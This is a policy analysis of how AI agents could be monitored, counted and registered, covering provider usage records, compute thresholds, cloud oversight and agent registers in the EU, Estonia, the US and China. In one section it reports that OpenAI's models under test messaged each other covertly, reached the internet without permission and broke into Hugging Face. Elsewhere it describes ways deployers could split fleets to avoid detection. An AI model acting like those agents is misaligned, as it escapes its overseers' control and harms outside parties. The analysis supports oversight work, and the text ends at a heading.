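Outsiders who can't see usage records can still read what companies publish about their products. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this for 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looking for 45 items of information on each. Using only public sources and corrections from the developers, they found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 items. Information was much scarcer on safety, testing and social impact, where 135 of the 240 items were empty.

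The developers of 25 of the 30 agents published no results from their own safety tests. Claude Code was the only product with public information on all eight safety items, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information on one. A company with an empty item may still have done testing, but nobody outside can check. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies replied with substantive comments.

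Customers often can't see much either. Twelve of the 30 products offered no way to monitor usage, or only warned users when they reached a limit. HubSpot, whose business software lets companies assemble their own agents, can't foresee everything its customers will use them for, and the customers can't inspect the OpenAI model those agents run on. Each company holds part of the record, and the index contains no example of anyone combining the parts.

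### Monitoring the few companies that run the best models

The case for making providers watch their customers' agents rests on how few companies supply the models. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index depend on three families of models, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. "Nearly all" overstates the share somewhat, since five of the 30 products come from Chinese companies, which Staufer and colleagues say run their own models. In *AgentLogs*, Claude ran 56.4% of the sessions and GPT 17.5%, with no model recorded for most of the rest. Those shares partly reflect which models GitHub offers, because its Copilot agent accounted for 98.8% of the runs.

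If three companies run the models behind most of the capable agents, a regulator needs to deal with only those three. According to this argument, dangerous agents are also likely to run on these companies' models, because a long and difficult attack needs the strongest model available.

Spending data gives this some support. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper that uses OpenRouter data, puts open-weight models at about 48% of tokens but only about 15% of spending. Customers were paying roughly five times as much per token for closed models, presumably because they wanted them for harder work. Providers of closed models would therefore have seen about half of the tokens on OpenRouter but a much larger share of the work, measured by spending.

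People can switch to open-weight models, as many on OpenRouter have, but a company hosting an open-weight model can monitor it as easily as a closed one. Stein and colleagues expect usage data to be hard to collect at scale only where application developers and individuals run models on their own hardware. But there are more hosts than closed-model developers, and a host that monitors its customers may lose them to one that doesn't. The best local models also lag behind the providers' by less than a year, so agents will probably soon be able to do locally what now requires a provider's model.

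Providers may also miss harmful work by customers who stay. A deployer can split a job across several accounts or providers so that no single record looks alarming. Nine of the 30 products in the index let users choose between providers, which makes it easy to split work between them even without meaning to hide anything. Anthropic cannot join requests into sessions, which makes the problem worse because calls that look harmless individually may be harmful in sequence.

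Another weakness is that companies choose which data to collect and which figures to release. Anthropic wrote that its data exist "because we chose to build the infrastructure to collect it". Anthropic, OpenAI and OpenRouter each have an interest in showing that use is growing.

Governments could fix much of this without reading anyone's conversations. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask companies for data such as the number of users, the volume of use by industry, the intended purpose of requests and how much applications use tools. Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it require businesses to answer surveys. Voluntary requests are quicker to arrange, but Stein and colleagues warn that the companies that share the most data may not be typical. A useful standard report on agents would count tool calls, sessions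 and accounts using the same definitions at every provider and host. The industry would first have to work out how to link requests into sessions, which Anthropic would like companies to work on together.

Monitoring by providers is worth requiring because it would cover most of the agents that can currently do the kinds of damage that are hardest to carry out. Providers can also stop an agent by cutting off its access to the model. Monitoring is a poor defence against spam and fraud, which people can carry out with local models, and it won't produce a count of agents. It will also cover a smaller share of agents if open-weight models keep gaining users and ability.

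### Agents inside the companies that do the monitoring

Providers monitor usage for risks from their customers, but AI companies are themselves among the heaviest users of agents. Johnston and colleagues found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as much output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Staufer and colleagues left agents used inside AI companies out of their index and described them as "much more opaque" than the products they covered.

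In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. This is the best-documented case of an internal agent causing harm outside the company running it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from beginning to end. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company couldn't say which model was responsible, or whether it was hosted or open-weight. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still did not identify a culprit. Without knowing which model was responsible, Hugging Face had no reason to ask one provider for its records rather than another.

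OpenAI's later account, published on 26 August, makes it possible to see who knew what at each point:

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | Agents in training were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff | Agents had disrupted an internal system; the leaders of the response didn't know that the agents had set up a message board |
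| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into its systems |
| 16 July | The public | Hugging Face's disclosure, with no source |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | An alert about suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Its own agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's involvement |

OpenAI had enough records for its researchers to reconstruct the events in detail once they knew what to look for. Its report quotes the agents' written reasoning from as early as 12 May. About eight weeks passed between the first warning signs and the disclosure, and OpenAI attributes part of the delay to not connecting what one team had seen with what another was investigating. The alert that led to the discovery came from OpenAI's own network, three days after Hugging Face had gone public.

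OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement that it had also run the test without the filters that stop its customer products from pursuing high-risk hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Anthropic's researchers had trouble telling tests from attacks in their customers' records, and OpenAI's test became an attack.

After that, OpenAI decided what outsiders learned and when. Within days, executives at other AI companies were asking for more details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. On 28 July, it added that the models had also used accounts on four other services. Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

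California's AI safety law, SB 53, didn't cover the incident, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that OpenAI itself had asked the state to strengthen the law. The state's attorney general used ordinary legal tools, first a subpoena and then, in November, a lawsuit. The suit accuses OpenAI of making agents without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. Members of Congress also proposed a bill on standards for securing agents.

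Stricter monitoring of customers would have changed none of this, since no customer was involved. A duty to report would have helped only from 20 July, when OpenAI had something to report, unless it also covered warning signs like those in May. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, investigated the models' behaviour by arrangement with OpenAI, but began only after the break-in. They published their own findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. Similar access during testing might have let outsiders see in May what one of OpenAI's own teams had seen.

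## Tracking agents through chips and cloud accounts

An agent that uses an open-weight model may leave no record with any model provider, but it still needs chips to run. Someone sold those chips or rents them out, so a regulator could try to find agents by tracing the hardware. Regulators already use computing power to identify the companies that train the most powerful models. Finding agents this way is much harder, because a trained model can do useful work with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it.

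### What the present rules measure

Training a leading model means running one very long calculation on thousands of scarce chips. Few companies can afford this, and most of the hardware is in two countries. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters and China about 15%. Ord (2025) explains in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a threshold on training compute lets regulators concentrate on a few potentially dangerous models and leave most others alone.

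The thresholds count operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) poses "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties unless it can rebut the presumption. Non-binding EU guidelines also treat 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a paper on governing models after release, points out that neither threshold creates any duty based on the computing power a model uses once it is running.

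The US Department of Commerce came closer to regulating the use of machines in January 2024, when it proposed identity checks on cloud customers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), US cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to identify foreign customers and report transactions that could lead to the training of certain AI models. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the proposal would also have implemented a 2021 order on cyberattacks. The AGORA database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the proposal as not enacted in March 2025.

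Under that rule, a cloud company would have verified the name of each foreign customer who rented a server. This would have helped an investigator who already knew which server an attack came from, but not someone trying to find agents, because a foreign customer could run thousands of them without training anything.

The 10^26 threshold no longer identifies the strongest models reliably either. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed this on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). These operation counts include later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN,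 2026) on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10^26 operations.

If the American rule had survived, it would therefore have missed most of the year's Claude models. A cutoff of 10^25 FLOPs would catch more of them, and a proposal for one was already under debate. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that it would burden smaller developers. He said the cutoff was about 100 times below the level of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure suggests that many leading models are much closer to the cutoff than Sacks said.

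Any fixed threshold also weakens over time. Ansari estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given ability falls by roughly a factor of three per year on the hardest tests. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations of training in 2024 would take about 10^25 in 2026.

Ord describes another way around a threshold, which is to spend more computing power when the model runs. A model can work on a problem for longer, or try it many times and keep the best answer. Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in this computing power is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. A model trained with 10^24 operations and then given 10,000 times the usual computing power per task would perform like one trained with

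10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) ≈ 10^27

operations. In practice, many techniques stop helping well before that point, though developers keep raising the limit.

Regulators could add the computing power used to run a model to the total used to train it. Ord thinks this would cause serious problems, because the same model could be under the threshold for one customer and over it for another, depending on how each used it.

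### A thousand agents in the cloud and at home

Even a threshold that counted use would have to be very low to catch a large group of agents. The token and hardware figures given earlier allow an estimate of such a group's computing needs, although they come from different studies and connecting them requires a few assumptions.

The coding agents in *AgentLogs* averaged 45.6 tool calls per session, and coding requests through OpenRouter averaged 61,007 tokens. If each tool call takes one request, and each agent does one session a day, an agent uses

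45.6 × 61,007 ≈ 2.8 million tokens

a day. Most of these are text that the model reads, not text that it writes. In the requests that Saad-Falcon and colleagues timed on consumer hardware, one token in nine was output. With the same proportions, the agent reads about 2.47 million tokens a day and writes about 309,000.

Their fastest card, which costs $8,900, wrote 386 tokens per second with a 35-billion-parameter model. For reading, the timings for the $599 card imply about 3,000 tokens per second, and the expensive card is unlikely to be slower. An agent's daily work then takes about 820 seconds of reading and 800 of writing, or 27 minutes. For a thousand agents, the number of cards is

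1,000 × 1,620 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 19

if the cards are busy day and night. If all the agents work during the same eight hours, they need about 56. If the software stores what it has already read and the model only has to write, nine would be enough. Serving several requests at once would reduce the number again, while a stronger model would raise it. Agents that worked without a break would each occupy a whole card, so a thousand of them could need up to 1,000 cards before any sharing.

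At one session a day, the thousand agents would need almost 500 years to reach a training threshold of 10^25 operations. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model uses about 10 billion parameters for each token, with about two operations per parameter, and the agents would perform about 5.6 × 10^19 operations a day. With a model as large as Nesov guesses Claude Opus 4 to be, at 450 billion parameters per token, they would still need 11 years.

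If the same agents ran on a thousand home computers, each with the $599 card and a 9-billion-parameter model, each computer would finish its agent's work in about two hours a day. A Mac Mini would take 11 hours. No computer would be short of capacity, and the owner's electricity bill would rise about as much as from a couple of hours of video games.

| | One cloud account | A thousand home computers |
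|---|---|---|
| Hardware for one session per agent per day | About 19 cards, always busy | A thousand computers, busy for about two hours a day |
| What a cloud company could notice | Who pays, how many cards, how hard they work, how much data goes in and out | Nothing |
| What it could learn only by looking inside the machines | Whether the load comes from agents, how many there are, what they are doing | Nothing |
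| Who could still notice something | The services the agents use | The services the agents use |

A customer who rents 19 cards doesn't stand out, because a small company that runs a chatbot or processes medical images might rent as many and keep them just as busy. The load doesn't show the number of agents either, since 19 busy cards could be serving a thousand agents that each work for half an hour or 19 that run continuously. Network traffic is a better clue, because agents contact many outside services while a chatbot mostly answers its own users. But a program that collects web pages for a search engine also contacts many outside services.

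No one has published a figure for the size at which a fleet becomes conspicuous. In the calculation, 10,000 agents need about 190 cards and 100,000 need about 1,900. A customer with 190 cards would probably be unusual at a small hosting company but not at Amazon or Microsoft. A customer with 1,900 would probably have an account manager at either of those two. A reasonable guess is therefore that a fleet starts to stand out between 10,000 and 100,000 agents. For comparison, Nesov estimates that Anthropic trained Opus 4 models with about 25,000 high-end chips. If those chips were no faster than the cards in the calculation, a fleet would need 1.3 million agents to occupy as many.

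These sizes assume that the customer isn't trying to hide. A customer could split a thousand agents among 50 accounts at several cloud companies, and each account would need less than half a card. Ord points out that running a model doesn't require a single large data centre, because it is much easier to spread across locations than training one.

A deployer could also buy the hardware. Nineteen of the $8,900 cards cost about $169,000, not including the machines to hold them, and at full power they draw about as much electricity as a home electric-car charger. A criminal group or a medium-sized company could keep them in an office and run a large fleet of agents that no cloud company could see.

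The number of cards per agent will change, but it is hard to say in which direction. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, so the hardware needed for a fixed level of ability falls quickly. But if agents improve by using more computing power per task, as Ord expects, they will need more cards. With 100 times the computing power per task, the thousand agents would need 1,900 cards, and the home computer that took two hours would take eight days. Cloud companies would then notice large fleets more easily, and home computers would fall further behind. This would make tracking chips more effective, although training thresholds would become less effective.

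### Which controls work on models in use

Ansari has made the most systematic assessment of what regulators could do about models after training, covering 20 mechanisms in three groups. Monitoring mechanisms record what a model does, verification mechanisms provide evidence that those records are true, and enforcement mechanisms limit what the model or its users can do. Ansari rated the readiness of each using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, most of it saved in May 2026.

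Fifteen of the 20, including usage records, rate limits, account identification and the power to suspend customers, have a commercial basis today, meaning that a large company already sells the underlying technology. Two need two to three years of integration work, two need longer research, and one is speculative. Ansari separately assesses whether the technology would give a regulator reliable information.

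The two mechanisms that cloud companies would find most useful for spotting agents are among the least mature. The first is workload classification. Many large models use different groups of parameters for different kinds of work, so a log of the groups in use could show what a model is doing. No company in the study offers such logs to customers, and whoever runs the model would have to collect them, which on a rented server is the customer. The second mechanism, the one Ansari calls speculative, measures the electricity and cost of each request.

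Rate limits are more practical. At Anthropic, new customers on the lowest tier can send 30,000 input tokens per minute, and the highest standard tier allows up to 10 million. If the thousand agents used Anthropic's models and spread their work evenly, they would send about 1.7 million per minute, counting text the model had read before. One account on the highest tier could support almost 6,000 such agents, compared with 17 on the lowest. A deployer who wanted to avoid a large, well-documented account would need almost 60 lowest-tier accounts to run all thousand. The limits exist mainly for billing and capacity, but they also make it harder to hide a fleet from a provider.

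Ansari also tested each mechanism against people who would try to defeat it, combining four roles (a model's developer, its deployer, its user and someone who retrains it) with three levels of resources. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources. None is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, though three give partial protection: running models in sealed hardware that can prove what it ran, cryptographic signatures on tool calls, and rate limits.

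Most mechanisms fail against a state deployer because they operate on a provider's platform, and a state can run models on its own servers. Ansari argues that rate limits still give partial protection because even a state needs commercial platforms to reach commercial scale. This is doubtful for agents, since a thousand of them fit on 19 cards by the fleet calculation.

People without the resources of a state can avoid a provider's platform by running an open-weight model at home. Ansari's ratings don't cover local use, which Ansari treats as a limitation. The 15 available mechanisms therefore apply mostly to agents that providers can already see. For models on consumer machines, Ansari suggests that regulators would have to turn to the chips themselves.

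One author assigned the readiness ratings. A second rater independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, chosen at random, and agreed exactly on five. Ansari reports a weighted kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from guessing, and the weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. The unweighted kappa is 0.53. With only seven items, one changed rating could move either figure a lot.

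The raters disagreed only on signatures on tool calls and access to a model's written reasoning. The second rater put both one step further from readiness. Both are among the 15, so accepting those ratings would leave 13, still a majority. The second rater did not check the separate judgements behind the finding that nothing is adequate against a state-level deployer.

Chips could in principle enforce rules wherever they are. Gomes proposes building checks into the hardware so that a chip can prove what it is running or limit unverified work. This is the only proposal here that could reach home computers. It would not cover the cards people already own, and a government that required it would be putting a monitoring device in private homes. Existing chip controls are also imperfect. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least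 $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months.

### Making cloud companies responsible for large fleets

Chan and colleagues make a more limited proposal. They argue that cloud companies could oversee agent deployments that use a lot of computing power, even where no model provider is involved. Large deployments deserve attention because one person can do far more with many agents, and the resources they use make them noticeable. Businesses rent computing power by default, and a cloud company can often run machines more cheaply than its customers can. A cloud company that found a large fleet of agents could ask the customer to prove that the agents keep activity logs or identify themselves to the services they contact.

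This proposal would work best for ordinary businesses, which have little reason to leave the cloud. A retailer with 50,000 agents would need hundreds of cards under a company account and could answer a questionnaire about them. The proposal would work less well against people who want to hide, because they can split their agents across accounts or buy their own cards. Chan and colleagues don't say how large a deployment must be for the proposal to apply. Based on the figures above, a threshold of about 200 cards would cover fleets of about 10,000 agents or more, along with many customers who run no agents at all.

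A cloud company that looked inside a rented server to check for agents could also see their requests, which may contain emails, medical notes or business plans. Chan and colleagues warn that cloud companies could infer sensitive information about users. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to monitoring communications, which raises harder legal questions than financial reporting does, and notes that it is unsettled whether privacy laws such as the EU's would allow such monitoring at the necessary level of detail.

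Sealed hardware could ease this conflict by proving which model a server was running without showing anyone the text. But it also prevents the cloud company from seeing what is running, so a customer who rented it without any duty to provide such proof would be harder to oversee than before.

Market concentration makes the privacy problem worse. Chan and colleagues point out that a handful of companies dominate cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. Governments could demand the data, and attackers could steal it from a company with poor security. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell their own AI models, so they would be collecting information about the agents of customers who had chosen a competitor's model.

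For most countries, those companies are also foreign. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. Someone in one country can rent a machine in another from a company based in a third, and Ansari describes how hard it is to decide whose rules apply. A government without large data centres of its own would have to ask another government or a foreign company for records about its own residents' agents.

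Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards, putting business uses ahead of personal ones and publishing how often governments request data. Cloud companies could also rely on their billing records and contact a customer only when that customer's chip count passed a published limit. The companies would not read anyone's requests, but they would have to trust the customer's answer about what the chips were doing.

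## Registering agents and their deployers

A register relies on deployers to come forward, so cloud companies don't have to look inside machines and providers don't have to read requests. Governments use the word "register" for different things. The EU's AI Act sets up a public database of certain AI systems, and Estonia plans to let people register a code for an agent that acts for them. In the United States, a Senate bill would have suppliers of consumer agents register with a regulator, and a House bill would encourage each organisation to keep its own inventory. Only the EU's database was law by December 2026.

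### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The AI Act's database lists systems by their use, whether or not they are agents. The uses that the Act treats as high-risk include hiring, credit, school admissions and policing. A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants must enter its name and contact details, the program's purpose, a short description of how it works and the countries where it is on sale. Anyone can read most entries, but only authorities can read those on policing and migration. An agent that sorts email or books flights needs no entry, however many people use it.

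The Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Someone who runs OpenClaw to manage their household therefore has no duties as a deployer. A business that uses a system doesn't have to register either. If a bank buys a credit-scoring agent, only the supplier's entry covers it, and that entry doesn't show how many customers the supplier has.

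A company could also give OpenClaw a folder of job applications and ask for a shortlist. OpenClaw's developers had no reason to register a general tool. Under the Act, a company that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose like this takes on the supplier's duties, including registration. A manager who set this up in an afternoon may well not know this, and nothing would alert a regulator to the use.

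The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A supplier that expects a delay has little reason to register early, so a small number of entries wouldn't show that few such systems exist.

### Estonia's code for a person's agent

In June 2026 an advisory board set up by Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, agreed to create "AI ID codes". According to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), the codes would let AI act for people, companies or organisations within clear limits and in a way others could verify and audit.

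The draft law that followed covers much less. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that a shared state register would link each code to a person, so that authorities could check on whose behalf an agent acts. An earlier version would have let companies register too, and individuals register several agents each. Under the current plan, registration is voluntary and starts with individuals, who can register one agent each. The government will assess how that works before going further.

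Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, argues that agents need state regulation because people already let them read email, check bank balances and buy flights, sometimes with the user's credit card details. The consultation on the draft law on AI agents lasted 12 days, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) in Деловые ведомости, a Russian-language business newspaper in Estonia. Practitioners, government agencies and lawyers criticised the draft.

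The most detailed objections that Daily Baltic reports came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's online government services. In 11 pages of comments, the company called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, said that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. He thinks an agent would need a way to log in and sign that is about as strong as the ID cards and phone-based systems (Mobile-ID and Smart-ID) that Estonians use to prove who they are online. He warned that overall security would fall if people gave broad authority to agents with weaker protection.

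If an agent only has to state its registration code, anyone who learns the code can have another agent state it, and the register would point to the wrong person. Even an honest entry shows that somebody registered the agent, but not that they approved a particular purchase. ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system* notes that Estonia's data protection regulator has also questioned what an entry could prove.

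Vahtras replied that the codes would only help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give agents identities of their own. This is a smaller aim than the "digital identities for AI agents" that the government announced in June. The reply also doesn't answer Ansper, because a marker that separates a person's actions from an agent's is useful only if an agent can't leave it off or copy someone else's.

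Estonia's cabinet approved a bill to create a code for AI agents on 12 November, as an amendment to the Public Information Act, according to Teige (2026), in *Estonia's Code for AI*. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that had. The bill still needs a vote in parliament. Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) reports that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt. The bill's stated purpose is to make it clear whether a person or their agent took an action, and to keep agents' actions safe, under control and tied to a particular person. That purpose does not address agents whose owners never register.

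### Approving the suppliers of consumer agents

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in June 2026. It would give people the right to send an agent to shop, post or change settings for them on large online platforms, defined as those with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes the Act as consumer protection for online commerce, which explains why registration is secondary in it.

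Under the draft, whoever operates or offers an agent must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agent can use a platform's official interface. This explicitly includes people who run an agent only for themselves, so the owner of a self-hosted copy of OpenClaw would have the same duty to register as a company with millions of customers. It is the only one of the four measures that would require anything of home users.

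The FTC could accept a self-attestation, the applicant's own statement that the agent meets the rules. The agency or an independent certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. If, hypothetically, 100,000 OpenClaw owners registered at once, meeting that deadline would take nearly 800 evaluations every working day. The FTC would probably have to approve most of them with little review.

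The FTC can remove a supplier from the register if its agent breaks its duties, such as protecting the user's data and acting in the user's interest. Platforms may then refuse the agent, but CyberScoop reports that the FTC can't bar them from dealing with suppliers that fail its standards. It also reports that suppliers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity. Suppliers would have to keep real-time records of what each agent does and provide them to the user, but not to the FTC. The register would therefore show who offers agents, but not how many are running or how busy they are.

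The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) expects a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents", which the government could update quickly to approve new services or curtail those that abuse consumers' trust. It also wants agents to show websites that they have valid authorisation. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) describes the aim similarly. A shopper could use such a list to choose an agent, but Warner doesn't present it as a way to find agents that nobody knows about.

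Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, and the U.S. Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The introduced version keeps the registry, according to a release from his office that day. The bill looks unlikely to advance soon. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress that month, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills.

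### An inventory in each organisation

The Stop Rogue AI Act is the measure that deals most directly with hidden agents. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, argues that most organisations can't reliably tell how many unauthorised agents run in their systems, who built them or what they can reach. Gottheimer, a Democrat, and his Republican co-sponsor Mike Lawler want the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding, checking and controlling agents.

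Sabin (2026) reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that NIST would have a year after the bill became law to write standards calling for a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents". Security software could use such an inventory directly, for instance to block any agent missing from it. The standards would also cover logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. They would be voluntary for most organisations, but companies that bid for federal contracts would face pressure to follow them, and federal agencies would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents.

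According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), Gottheimer said the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". The bill that Sabin and Gottheimer's office describe is much weaker. Shops and private clinics could ignore its standards, home users would not be covered, and each organisation would keep its own list, with no national total. Some of the bill's backers also sell related products. Infoblox, which sells tools for managing domain names, praised the bill for promoting discovery standards that use the domain name system. Those standards may work well for agents that companies publish under a web address, but a copy of OpenClaw on a laptop normally has no such address.

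Every method of finding agents inside an organisation misses some, particularly those on personal machines, so any inventory will be incomplete. A standard could raise the quality of the searches and make organisations' results comparable, which would improve on the surveys that now supply most of the figures.

China has already tried a simple inventory. CyberDesserts, citing Bloomberg, reports that on 11 March 2026 the authorities restricted state-run enterprises and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices. Bank employees had to declare existing installations for a security review, and the restrictions extended to personal phones connected to company networks. Meanwhile, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built on OpenClaw. CyberDesserts does not say how many installations employees declared. The exposed instances it found on Chinese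 cloud servers mostly belonged to developers and start-ups, so they do not show whether bank staff complied.

| Measure | Who has to act | What the record holds | Who is outside it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act database | Suppliers of high-risk systems; public authorities that use them | Supplier, purpose, how the system works | Personal use; agents with no high-risk use | Law since 2024; Commission has proposed delaying the duties to as late as December 2027 |
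| Estonian agent code | Nobody; individuals may register | Link between one agent and one person | Companies; anyone who doesn't want a code | Cabinet approved the bill on 12 November |
| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Anyone whose agent uses a large platform's official interface | Operator or supplier of the agent | Agents that don't use that interface | Introduced on 21 July, in committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and contractors; others may | Each organisation's own list of agents | Home users; organisations that opt out | Introduced in September |
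| Chinese restrictions | Bank staff, on existing OpenClaw installations | Installations that staff declare | The general public and most private firms | Took effect in March |

### Who would register

A company that sells a shopping agent would probably register under Warner's bill, because large platforms could otherwise turn its customers away. An Estonian has little reason to get a code until a bank or shop asks for one. A company that depends on federal contracts would keep an inventory because its customers required it.

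An employee who runs OpenClaw against company rules gains nothing by declaring it. The Chinese banks can discipline staff who fail to declare, but they still need another way to find them. A hobbyist's agent that logs in through a browser with the hobbyist's own password doesn't use the platform's official interface, so the duty in Warner's draft wouldn't apply, and the login would look ordinary to the platform.

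A fraudster who sends phishing emails from a home computer has every reason to stay off a registry that authorities can search. But if shops and payment services treat registered agents as trustworthy, a fraudster may want an entry, and self-attestation would make one easy to get.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July are a useful test of these proposals, since Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Warner cited the incident when presenting his bill, and Gottheimer's office also mentions it. OpenAI was testing unreleased models, so no consumer had sent them to a platform. They were not high-risk products on the EU market and had no Estonian owner. Better inventories might have helped OpenAI connect what its teams already knew, but they would not have let Hugging Face identify whose agent was in its systems unless the agent carried an identity that it couldn't discard.

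### What the entries show about the rest

Suppose there are 1,000 agents, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 do something harmful. If 60% of the ordinary agents and 2% of the harmful ones have entries, the register contains 540 + 2 = 542 agents. That leaves 360 ordinary and 98 harmful agents outside it, so the harmful share among the unregistered is

98 ÷ (360 + 98) ≈ 21%

compared with 10% among all agents. An unregistered agent is thus about twice as likely to be harmful as an agent picked at random, but almost four in five unregistered agents are still ordinary. The result depends on who registers:

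| Ordinary agents that register | Harmful agents that register | Entries | Harmful share of registered | Harmful share of unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 182 | 1.1% | 12.0% |
| 60% | 2% | 542 | 0.4% | 21.4% |
| 95% | 2% | 857 | 0.2% | 68.5% |
| 60% | 50% | 590 | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| 20% | 50% | 230 | 21.7% | 6.5% |

If 2% of harmful agents register, about 89% of ordinary ones would have to register before most unregistered agents were harmful. In the last row, fraudsters register at a higher rate than everyone else, so a registered agent is more likely to be harmful than an unregistered one. That could happen early in a voluntary scheme, when honest users see no need for a code but scammers can already benefit from a "trusted" label.

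Most services would also meet far fewer than one harmful agent in ten. If the same 100 harmful agents were among 100,000, and 95% of ordinary agents were registered, 4,995 ordinary agents would still be unregistered. The 98 unregistered harmful agents would make up about 2% of all unregistered agents. A service that blocked every unregistered agent would mostly be blocking harmless customers, though it might accept that if getting a code were quick and free.

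The regulator sees only the number of entries. A register with 542 agents could come from 1,000 agents of which 54.2% registered, or from 5,420 of which 10% did. Entries can also remain after the agents stop running, much as internet scans still pick up abandoned OpenClaw servers. A limit of one agent per person would make Estonia's register a list of people. OpenAI's Codex records show that some people run several agents at once, and they would presumably use one code for all of them or leave the others unregistered.

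Drone registration is the closest familiar duty, but it doesn't supply the missing compliance rate. The United States requires owners to register drones heavier than 250 grams, and one registration covers all of a recreational flyer's drones, so that list also counts owners. To work out compliance, an agency needs a separate estimate of the drones in use, which it can roughly build from sales. Sales wouldn't give a similar estimate for OpenClaw, because it is free and people can copy it. A drone is also a physical object that can carry a number for a police officer to read. For that reason alone, drone owners probably comply more often than agent owners would.

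### Where a partial register helps

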